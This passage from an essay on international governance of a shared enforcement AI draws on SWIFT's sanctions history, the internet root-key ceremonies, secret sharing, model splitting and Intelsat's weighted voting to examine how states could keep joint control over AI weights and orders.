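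Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that it is as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves the request, SWIFT must hand over the data. Overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can then block individual searches. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Europol handled 33 requests in that time, taking two days each on average. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 (about 0.4 percent) as too broad. That low rate could reflect careful analysts or lenient overseers. The EU review team also checked 20 searches of its own choosing and found no breach.

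Moving the data gave the EU a veto it had lacked while a complete copy was stored in the United States, and the European Parliament used that veto to get better terms. But the Treasury still receives messages in bulk, which it keeps and searches on its own premises, and it can still demand messages stored in the American zone. The location of AI data centres raises the same problem, because a single full copy in state A would give A everything, wherever the headquarters were.

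European governments also came to value the programme. They and Europol asked the Treasury for 508 searches in the same three years, and almost half of all the leads went to Europol. This gives Europol a reason to approve the American requests it is supposed to check.

### Iranian banks in 2012 and 2018

In early 2012, the American campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran demanded that SWIFT drop Iran's banks, and US senators introduced an amendment to impose sanctions on SWIFT. The company first defended its work with Iran and then promised to find "the right multilateral legal framework", according to PYMNTS's *UANI Calls on SWIFT's Board of Directors to Take Action*. The group also wrote to SWIFT's directors individually.

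On 15 March, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list. SWIFT (2012) announced that the decision "forces" it to act, and disconnected the banks two days later. The American threat came first, but the EU wanted the same result, so SWIFT did not have to choose between them.

In August 2012, the United States made the threat permanent with a law that allows the president to sanction anyone who knowingly provides messaging services to Iran's central bank or other listed Iranian banks. The US Code's *Reports on, and authorization of imposition of sanctions* (2021) exempts a provider that has already cut off these banks because its own country's law required it. This exemption protected SWIFT as long as European and American policy agreed.

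Many of the Iranian banks rejoined SWIFT in 2016 under the Iran nuclear deal. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, but the EU stayed in and wanted the banks to remain connected. On 2 November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said SWIFT would risk sanctions unless it disconnected every US-designated Iranian institution "as soon as technologically feasible", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran Sanctions* (2018).

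Three days later, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks' access to its network. No EU law required this. SWIFT's statement cited the stability of the global financial system. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access* pointed out that the statement did not mention American sanctions, which returned the same day. Guarascio and Strupczewski (2018) reported that the European Commission found the decision "rather ... regrettable".

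### Threats to directors and their banks

The United States could not easily shut SWIFT out of its financial system, because American banks depend on the network too. FDD's *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018), a memo by a Washington think tank that supported the pressure on Iran, said the 2012 law allowed the Treasury to penalise SWIFT's officials, or the banks represented on its board, instead of the cooperative itself, so the network would keep running.

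PYMNTS's *SWIFT Caught Up In The Squeeze Over The Iran Deal* lists asset freezes, travel bans and limits on a bank's business in the United States among the possible penalties. A large international bank relies on American banks to make dollar payments, so losing access to them could threaten its survival. Any director from such a bank would have known this when deciding whether to keep Iran connected.

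American officials disagreed about how far to go. Axios' *The White House's next Iran fight* (2018) reported in August that some were hinting at sanctions on SWIFT's officials. In October, Al-Monitor (2018) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mnuchin was telling foreign governments that the United States would stop pushing SWIFT to expel the banks. In November, he publicly restored the threat but said non-designated Iranian banks could stay connected for humanitarian trade. The United States never had to carry out the threat.

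The evidence that the threat worked is circumstantial but strong. SWIFT acted on the day the sanctions returned, without a European order, and called its decision regrettable. The effect of the personal threats is less clear, since the risk to the directors' banks alone might have been enough.

The earlier voting formula helps explain why the board's composition offered so little protection. A board of 25 directors can resist its strongest member only if that member can count on no more than 12 votes. American banks can propose only two directors, well within the limit. But if the United States can threaten every director whose bank needs dollars, it may be able to count on nearly all 25 votes, in which case no voting threshold will help.

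The keyholders of an enforcement AI would be vulnerable to the same pressure. Suppose an engineer holds C's key, and her employer sells most of its products in A. A could threaten to freeze her savings or ban her employer from its market, and she might then sign an order she would otherwise refuse. Secret votes would make it harder to punish one keyholder for her vote, but A could still threaten all of them over the result. Choosing keyholders with no money or business in A would work better, though few qualified people may meet that condition if A dominates the industry.

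### Why the EU's blocking statute did not help

The EU had a law against this kind of pressure. Its blocking statute of 1996, which it updated in August 2018, prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1101* (2018), a company can ask for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU.

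A company can also stop doing business with Iran for its own commercial reasons. The EU's guidance left companies free to make their own assessment of the economic situation, according to Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer. The New York State Bar Association says the authorities could punish a company only if they showed that it had left because of American law. SWIFT now says it suspended the Iranian banks "based on an assessment of the economic situation", which closely follows the guidance's wording.

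Enforcement was also up to the member states, and Belgium was among those that did not appear to have implemented the statute at all, according to a commentary quoted in niepelt.ch's *Legal Commentary on U.S. Iran Sanctions and the EU's Blocking Statute*. Even a diligent Belgian government would have had little leverage because, as Mondaq's *Blocked Out* explains, the American penalty was to deny companies access to crucial parts of the US economy. A European fine as large as that loss would only have left SWIFT facing two ruinous penalties. To protect SWIFT's directors, the EU would have needed to replace what their banks stood to lose or threaten the United States with a comparable loss.

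The Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) later considered whether the statute let a company use its ordinary right to end a contract with an Iranian bank. It ruled that December that if the evidence suggests the company was complying with American sanctions, the company may have to prove it had other reasons. The ruling made the statute somewhat stronger, but it came three years too late to affect the SWIFT case.

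Later rulings made it easier to get permission to comply with American sanctions. In July 2023, the EU's General Court found that the Commission did not have to weigh the interests of the party under sanctions when granting permission (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). In December 2025, the court upheld permissions for Clearstream, a German securities depository, to comply with American sanctions on Iran (Cassidy Levy Kent, *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision*, 2025). By then the EU had restored its own sanctions on Iran.

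### Lawful pressure or capture?

SWIFT describes itself as a neutral utility with no authority to make sanctions decisions. It says it must follow EU law because it is a Belgian company, and it calls the 2018 suspension an "isolated event". But FDD points out that in March 2017 SWIFT said it would disconnect the remaining North Korean banks, although they were not under EU sanctions. A Commission spokesperson then called the disconnection a commercial matter for SWIFT. The company therefore had some discretion.

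One can also argue that no state captured SWIFT. The United States had jurisdiction over a data centre on its territory, the EU had jurisdiction over a Belgian company, and any state may decide who can use its banks. The EU used its own power over SWIFT to cut off Russian banks in 2022 and 2025, even though Russia's central bank had joined the wider oversight forum. SWIFT's members put its headquarters in Belgium and a data centre in the United States, so they could expect both governments to apply their laws.

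This argument is convincing for the subpoenas and the EU's orders. It is weaker for November 2018, when the United States used access to its market to stop a Belgian company from serving banks that EU law allowed it to serve. SWIFT may well have followed its own procedures, so the suspension would not count as capture if the only test were the board's consent. But that consent is poor evidence of joint control if refusing could have ruined the directors' banks. A charter for an enforcement AI would have to treat threats against voters and keyholders as breaches in themselves.

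### The slow growth of alternatives

This kind of pressure may eventually reduce American power, because it gives other countries a reason to build networks the United States cannot influence. A 2018 opinion piece in Business Standard warned that American overreach could push Europe to build one. FDD thought this unlikely, since no credible alternative had appeared after 2012 and no legitimate bank would give up access to the American financial system.

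Europe's first attempt supports FDD's view. In 2018 the EU planned a payment channel for trade with Iran, and France, Germany and Britain set it up in January 2019 as INSTEX. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023 after hardly any further use.

Russia and China have had more success. Russia began building its own messaging network in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of cutting it off from SWIFT. China opened CIPS, a system for payments in its own currency, in 2015. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, over 40 percent more than the year before. American pressure explains only part of this growth, since China also wants to use its currency more in trade. Many banks still reach CIPS through SWIFT messages. In October 2025 the European Central Bank decided to continue preparing a digital euro for a possible launch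 in 2029, partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign payment companies.

None of these systems replaces access to dollars, which gave the 2018 threat its force. Western governments have also acted against the alternatives. In 2024 the EU banned its companies outside Russia from connecting to the Russian network, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining it could expose them to sanctions.

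An American president who threatens SWIFT can get a result within days, while the harm to the United States may come decades later, under a successor. The members of an enforcement AI could not rely on the prospect of a rival system to restrain A in a dispute over a three-month training run. They would need a working rival system before the dispute began.

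## The internet's root key and secrets split among countries

The United States could threaten SWIFT's directors because their banks needed dollars. The internet's naming system has a master key, and its 21 keyholders are much harder to threaten this way. They come from 17 countries, and none of them works for the organisations that run the system. However, the key itself is in two buildings in the United States.

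The internet's naming system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Internet providers run machines called resolvers to look up names for their customers. A resolver starts from the root zone, a public file that lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .de, and the servers responsible for each. Anyone who can fake a reply to a resolver can send its users to the wrong machine. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures that let resolvers detect fakes. Each level's signatures confirm the keys of the level below, and the root key is at the top.

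The private half of the root key makes signatures, and the public half lets anyone check them. Every resolver that checks signatures stores the public half as its trust anchor, the one key it accepts without proof. The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone's daily contents with a separate key. That key changes every three months, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN, a non-profit in Los Angeles that coordinates the naming system, looks after the root key through its IANA operation.

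### Three keyholders out of seven

About four times a year, ICANN's staff and keyholders from around the world hold a ceremony to use the root key, either in Culpeper, Virginia, or in El Segundo, California. Each site keeps the key inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a module works only after three of the site's seven "crypto officers" have supplied their smartcards. Five officers could block a ceremony at one site by refusing, but ICANN could move it to the other, so blocking it completely would require ten of the fourteen officers to refuse, five at each site.

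Seven other people each keep a share of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key if the modules fail. They cannot sign anything by themselves, because the encrypted backups stay at the two sites.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one American among the fourteen crypto officers, and two Americans and one Chinese person among the seven people with backup shares. No country has more than one officer at either site, so no government can reach the threshold just by giving orders to its own citizens. Staff follow a published script, auditors check the work, and anyone can watch online. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant's account, describes staff working in an inner secure zone while the witnesses look on.

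The officers' smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and the officers take home the keys to the boxes. IANA requires each site to store everything it needs to activate the modules. It also publishes the PIN that all the smartcards share, 11223344. Publishing the PIN is less careless than the eight zeros in the Minuteman story, because the system never relied on keeping it secret. The system relies on controlling who can reach the cards, but anyone who controls the building can drill the boxes open to reach them.

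### Two emergencies in 2020

On 11 February 2020, staff at El Segundo were about to replace the lock on a safe when the safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault posed no threat to the contents. A locksmith had to drill into the safe, which a participant wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) took two days instead of the few hours everyone expected. In *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020), Davies, IANA's head, put the work at about 20 hours, partly because the drilling set off mechanisms meant to defeat burglars. The postponed key-signing ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February, before the keyholders had to fly home.

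By then the pandemic was spreading, and the next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April. In March, IANA proposed using three keyholders' credentials in their absence, by borrowing the keys to their boxes or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. But without a ceremony the signatures would expire in July, and resolvers that check them would stop finding websites.

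ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) list four fallback plans, from an ordinary ceremony to no signing. ICANN chose the third, a ceremony in El Segundo with only Los Angeles staff in the room. According to Domain Incite, the officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, and four of them mailed their keys. Local stand-ins used the keys while the officers watched by video and could object. The staff also signed nine months of material instead of the usual three, and ICANN released it one quarter at a time.

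The keyholders had agreed to this and ICANN had consulted widely, so it was not capture. But according to the board's minutes, the sites were "expressly designed" to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. The foreign keyholders' veto therefore depends on ICANN's willingness to wait for them. The nine months of signatures also meant that ICANN did not need the keyholders until early 2021, so they had no leverage before then. If B's leverage over an enforcement AI comes from supplying a signature every month, the charter should stop A from collecting a year's worth in advance.

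### What the United States could do with custody

The drilling gives a rough estimate of b, the time to bypass. One locksmith needed about 20 hours to open the safe. According to Davies, ICANN had already drilled the boxes of two keyholders who resigned. A government team with better tools and ICANN's floor plans could probably have a module and three smartcards working within a day or two. The team would not need to extract the root key, because the module would sign whatever they gave it.

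With such signatures, the United States could forge a chain of keys down to any name on the internet. To read the mail of E's trade ministry, it would also have to intercept the ministry's internet traffic. It could then answer a request for the mail server's address with the address of its own machine. Websites and many mail servers have separate certificates, so a forged address would not always be enough.

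A raid would leave drilled boxes, torn tamper-evident bags and gaps in the camera footage. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the root key once it knows of a theft. A forged signature is evidence too, since anyone who saves a copy can prove that somebody used the key outside a ceremony. But if the United States sent forgeries only to E's ministry, nobody else would see them. The United States might also order ICANN's staff to keep quiet about the raid. In the SWIFT case, the public didn't learn of the American subpoenas for more than four years.

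The United States could also close both sites. In 2020, ICANN worried that the buildings' owner or a government might shut it out, and it discussed with the US government how to keep its access. Closing the sites would take effect slowly, whereas A could stop an AI data centre immediately by cutting its power. After a closure, Verisign could keep using the signatures it already had, which under the April 2020 plan would run out about ten weeks after the ceremony.

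An easier route for the United States is to leave the root key alone and give orders to Verisign. If Verisign deleted a country's domain and signed the new root zone in the usual way, resolvers would accept it, but everyone would notice. IANA's *Revocation of a country-code top-level domain* says that disputes over a country's domain should normally go to that country's own institutions. ICANN refused when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's domain in 2022, but it has never had to refuse such an order from Washington.

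The US government once had more formal power over the system. A report reposted in Security.NL's *Department of Homeland and Security wants master key for DNS* described a proposal to put the root key firmly in government hands. ICANN got the key, but had to follow the US Department of Commerce's requirements, according to *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010). The department gave up its oversight contract in 2016, but the modules stayed where they were.

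### How other operators could respond

The other countries could respond well to a seizure of the root key, because the key is useful only while their resolvers accept it. The trust anchor is a setting on each operator's own machine, so operators in B, C, D and E could delete the American key, take the last good copy of the root zone, sign it with their own new key and carry on. Organisations in several countries run the servers that distribute the root zone, and they do not take orders easily. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, recalled in a comment on CircleID in March 2026 that the operators had made a major change to those servers without ICANN's consent.

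The difficulty is getting everyone to switch together. ICANN has changed the root key only twice, in October 2018 and October 2026, and the second change took years of preparation. ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it when the modules reached the end of their supported life, according to slides on NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' site. It generated another in 2024, published it on 11 January 2025 and started signing with it 21 months later. ICANN said that by July 2026 more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their settings had adopted the new key. The change on 11 October went as planned, although ICANN received reports of trouble on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

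An emergency change would have to be much faster. Many resolvers adopt a new root key automatically about 30 days after it appears, as the dates in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* imply. But they adopt it because the old key has signed it, and that signature can't be trusted if a thief has the old key. Operators would have to install a new key by hand or through a software update. In 2020, ICANN considered a similar worldwide campaign to have operators switch off signature checking, and expected a high risk of widespread outages. The United States could therefore use a stolen key for weeks, but eventually everyone would stop accepting it.

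A post to a European operators' list, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, objects that both sites are on US soil. In 2020 Davies asked whether the sites needed rethinking and considered storing a spare root key elsewhere. A third site in Europe or Asia would prevent the United States from closing every site, but it would add the usual risks of a second host state, and each site would sit unused longer between ceremonies.

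### Splitting a secret

The people with backup shares for the root key rely on secret sharing, which lets several parties hold a secret that none of them knows. Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

Suppose three states want to split the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They calculate modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. State 1 gets f(1) = 10, state 2 gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and state 3 gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

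Two points determine a line. States 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope once from state 1's share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. States 2 and 3 find the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and subtract it twice from state 2's share to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The shares of states 1 and 3 differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

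On its own, State 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits, so all eleven remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Real systems use enormous numbers in place of 11. To require k shares, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a five-of-seven scheme uses degree four.

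Secret sharing protects a key only until the states use it. They then have to combine their shares, and the machine that does this holds the whole key. If the machine is in A, A can write down the 7 and use it again without the others.

### Signing without ever assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid that moment. Each member makes a partial signature with its own share, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into a complete one.

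To see how this works with the same numbers, suppose the signature on an order is the key times a number that stands for the order, modulo 11. If the order's number is 4, the correct signature is 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. State 1 multiplies its share by 4 and gets 10 × 4 = 40, which is 7. State 2 gets 2 × 4 = 8. Doubling state 1's result and subtracting state 2's extends the line back to x = 0 and gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The states have produced the correct signature without either learning the key.

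This toy version is useless in practice, because anyone who sees the order and the signature can divide the signature by the order to find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. The members can also create their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key.

*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen et al., 2025) describes a version in which anyone can check the group's signature without learning which members made it. Like a secret vote, this would protect individual keyholders from A, but it would also make it harder to find out who had approved a bad order.

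Each module contains the whole root key, and the smartcards only unlock it. If the operators used threshold signatures instead, the crypto officers could keep their shares of the key in their own countries, and raiders in Culpeper would find at most one share. Davies asked in 2020 whether the operators should rely more on "logical sharing" of this kind. But a device in somebody's home is harder to guard and audit than a vault.

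### Weights have to be readable to run

For an enforcement AI, a split signing key controls which orders are valid. If chips in all five states carry out only orders with four signatures, A needs three foreign signatures for each new order. If A steals enough shares, the others can tell the chips in their own territory to stop accepting the old key, just as resolvers can drop a root key.

The members can encrypt the model weights and split the key so that four of them must cooperate to decrypt them. But ordinary chips cannot run an encrypted model, so the data centre in A has to decrypt the weights the first day it runs the model. If A's engineers can read the machine's memory, they can save a copy that will still work even if the others later withhold their shares or change the key.

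Copying does not take long either. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits on a single large disk, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it out of the building in less than 14 minutes. The members could restrict the connection, but A could still remove the disk. If A's data centre trained the model, A could have copied the weights even earlier, because they were readable there throughout the training.

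Four keyholders who think they are approving one day's work are therefore giving the host permanent access, unless something else stops it from reading the memory. One proposal for a joint AGI project, which would require six of nine shares to unlock the weights, has the same weakness. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only in a part of the chip that the owner cannot read.

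### Running a model that nobody can read

Cryptographers have two ways to compute with numbers that stay secret. One, secure multi-party computation, applies secret sharing to the whole calculation. Suppose the number 7 is already split among the three states as the shares 10, 2 and 5. A second secret, 2, is then split with the line 2 + 5x, which gives the shares 7, 1 and 6 modulo 11. To add the secrets, each state adds its own two shares, and the results are 6, 3 and 0, again modulo 11. States 1 and 2 can combine their results as before to get 2 × 6 − 3 = 9, which is 7 + 2, without any state seeing either secret.

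Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the states have to exchange messages. A language model does billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so the network between the states becomes a bottleneck. But A's data centre holds only random-looking shares of the weights, so A gains nothing by copying them. In some versions, a majority can finish the calculation if the rest drop out, which would protect the system against a power cut in A. These versions need more than half of the members to be independent of A, the same condition as in the voting formula, n of at least 2c + 1.

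Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. A could host the entire system without being able to read the weights, and the members could use a split key to decrypt only the answers. They would have to check what they were decrypting, since A might hide the encrypted weights among the answers.

Both methods require far more computation than ordinary processing. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) put the overhead for each multiplication at more than 1,000 times with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times with multi-party computation, and concluded that neither could be used to train large models. Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, but in 2023 a multi-party system called PUMA still needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word)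 to run LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have taken about three and a half days. Newer systems that use graphics chips are a good deal faster, but the leading models are also much larger than LLaMA-7B.

An enforcement AI may not need a leading model for every task. A small detector that looks for training runs in power-meter readings does far less arithmetic than a chatbot, and researchers had run small models under both methods by 2018. The members could run that detector under multi-party computation and accept weaker protection for a larger model that reads documents. PUMA also assumed that its three servers would follow the protocol and not pool their shares, so the members would have to put the servers in different countries. Even then, if A could ask the system enough questions, it could train an imitation on the answers.

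### DeepMind's model-splitting experiments

In 2018, Martic, Leike and their colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a method that needs less computation. They would split the model into pieces and give each party a different one. A neural network processes its input in layers, so one party, A, could hold the first layer and another, B, the rest. A would run its layer and send the results to B to finish the calculation. In training, B would then send back the corrections for A's layer. Neither could run or train the model without the other, and splitting it would add little computation.

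This gives B custody of something A lacks, but A can try to retrain the missing part. The team assumed an attacker with all of the training data and every weight outside that part. They measured the hardness of the attack as the compute needed for retraining by the fastest available method, divided by the compute used in the original training. A hardness of 0 means that replacing the missing part takes no compute, and 1 means that it takes as much as training the whole model again.

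To estimate it, they trained several networks, reset one part of each to random values, and counted the training steps each needed to recover. Two networks recognised images, and the others learned to play video games or move around simulated 3D spaces. Both image networks needed about 40 percent of the original training to recover fully, though they often regained most of the lost performance much sooner.

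The number of missing weights made little difference to how hard a network was to complete. Two versions of one image network differed about tenfold in size but were equally hard to complete. The game-playing networks were harder to complete than the image networks, because a damaged player no longer produces good games to learn from. Recordings of the intact player's games made the attacker's task much easier. A host that keeps logs of an enforcement AI's work would have the same advantage.

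If the original training took 90 days, 40 percent of that is 36 days on the same machines, or 18 days on twice as many. In the earlier example, the other members took 10 days to notice a seizure and another 30 to respond, so they would be at least four days late. The true hardness is at most 40 percent, since Martic and colleagues tried only a few ways of retraining and thought much faster ones probably existed.

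Later work on language models gives more reason for doubt. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by querying the company's public interface. The same year, Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that they could remove up to half the layers from some open models and, after brief retraining, lose little accuracy on question-answering tests. They removed the layers that mattered least, so a careful split could work better by giving B the layers that matter most.

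Splitting also lets either party stop the system at any time, because the model needs every piece. The members could give spare copies of each piece to other states, but if A controlled enough of those states, it could assemble the whole model without retraining.

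## Intelsat and a proposed AGI project with weighted votes

The people who hold shares of the internet's root key have an equal say, but a state that pays for most of a system usually wants more. Weighted voting is one way to provide it. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites, gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the network. The philosopher William MacAskill has since proposed that a group of democracies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under similar rules.

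The United States could have built the satellite network alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) attributes American interest in partners to the Cold War. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network mainly for rich countries. It also needed some cooperation, because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

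### Sixty-one votes in a hundred

The American member of Intelsat was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company Congress had provided for in 1962. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the 1964 terms, which gave Comsat 61 percent of the votes at the start. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each, and 15 other countries shared the rest. These shares were based on estimates of telephone traffic. Including long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, raised the American share.

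When new countries joined, every original member's share shrank in proportion, but the newcomers could never hold more than 17 percent between them. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 83 percent of its original 61 percent, or about 50.6 percent, which was always enough to settle ordinary questions alone.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes besides Comsat's. Western Europe had 30.5 of the other 39 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5, so Comsat would be four votes short if all the Europeans refused. But for decisions about getting the first satellites into service, the requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision for 60 days, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with Comsat. They also could not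 prevent a meeting by staying away, because the quorum was only 8.5 votes besides Comsat's.

MacAskill and Hadshar report that the members made most decisions unanimously. That could mean that Comsat listened to the others, or that the others saw no point in voting against it.

### The member that ran the satellites

Comsat also managed the system on everyone's behalf. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most of the contractors and operated the satellites. Contracts above $500,000 needed the other members' approval, but Comsat wrote the proposals they judged. The other members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs, though Comsat had to agree to the choice.

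A satellite in orbit is on no state's territory, so whoever can send it commands has custody in practice. Some of the control stations were outside the United States, but *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) notes that Comsat, as manager, acted for Intelsat in the contracts to lease and operate the ones in Italy and Australia. The United States was also the only member with rockets to launch the satellites.

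The other members did control the ground stations in their own countries. France could have refused to connect calls at its end, which would have made an American satellite over the Atlantic useless for calls to Paris. This gave the allies leverage that took effect immediately and did not depend on their votes.

### The agreement of 1971

The 1964 terms were temporary. Intelsat's permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) replaced them in February 1973. The new agreement based each member's votes on its actual use of the satellites, but no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors.

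To pass an important decision, the board needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40 percent of the votes, Comsat could keep a proposal from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 24, any 21 governors could still pass it, so Comsat needed three other governors on its side to block it. Under the 1964 terms, Comsat alone could pass ordinary decisions and block any decision, but it lost both powers under the new terms.

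Comsat also lost its job as manager. Its contract was to end six years after the agreement took effect, and a director general who answered to the board would take over. The headquarters stayed in Washington. Satellites used only for national security remained outside the agreement, much as Euratom's treaty leaves out material for defence.

### Why the allies gained

The 1964 voting rules explain little of this change, because they let the allies block or delay certain proposals but not reduce Comsat's share.

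The commitment to renegotiate mattered more. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and obliged the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members hoped to have new terms in force by January 1970, but the old terms would continue until new ones replaced them. The talks lasted more than two years, and the new terms took effect three years late. Comsat kept its majority in the meantime, so the United States lost nothing from the delay.

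The allies' bargaining power at the conference depended on what they could do without the United States. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a second negotiation and the Americans wanted to delay it. By the time it took place, several members were interested in satellites of their own, and the United States wanted European help in space. In a letter published by the US State Department, an American official looked for a way to keep Intelsat strong and secure European cooperation in the programme that would follow the Apollo Moon landings.

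The allies' growing capability was therefore probably the main cause, and the date gave them an occasion to use it. One case isn't enough to be sure, because the United States also had less reason to resist by then. It had wanted control early on mainly so it could choose a type of satellite that could serve the whole world. By 1969 it had a global network, so it needed the votes less.

With AI, the dominant member's lead may grow instead. A promise to renegotiate in five years is worth much less to the other members if they are weaker by then. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would be less willing to make the same trade in that case. A charter could automatically reduce the dominant member's share on fixed dates, so that it would gain nothing by prolonging the talks.

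### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill set out his own plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan a best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs than the companies would otherwise attempt. The project would also enforce a limit on AI by stopping members from training the most advanced models elsewhere. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

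| Who would hold the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it does not train very large models without permission and does not attack the members. Votes are allocated according to equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, deciding when to release a model and setting the values it should follow, need a two-thirds majority.

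### The case for an American majority

MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, even though he does not want any single country to control superintelligence. His main reason is feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is a project controlled entirely by the United States, in which other countries would have no vote. An American majority also allows quick decisions on everyday matters, while the two-thirds rule protects the other countries on the most important decisions.

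He says the United States would gain money, foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and perhaps more trust from its own scientists. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. He suggests that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

This is a reasonable argument for why the United States might join, but a weaker one that the other members could later hold it to the terms. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes the chips. But they add that this could change once the United States has enough chips to develop AGI. Every satellite call to France needed a French ground station, whereas a Dutch machine is needed only to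 make the chip, not to run it. If the Netherlands stopped its deliveries, American data centres would keep running on the chips they had.

### How often a vote is decisive

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member's vote is decisive. A member is decisive in a combination of members if the combination has enough votes to pass a proposal but would not without that member. The member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

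The American lawyer John Banzhaf used this method in 1965 to criticise the board of Nassau County, New York. Its members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal together. No proposal could pass without two of them, because one of them and the three smaller members had at most 56 votes combined. The member with 21 votes could therefore never affect the outcome.

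The same calculation works for the Forethought plan if each of the other three groups votes as a bloc and all the equity counts. Under a simple majority, the United States has 52 votes and needs nobody else, so it has all the power.

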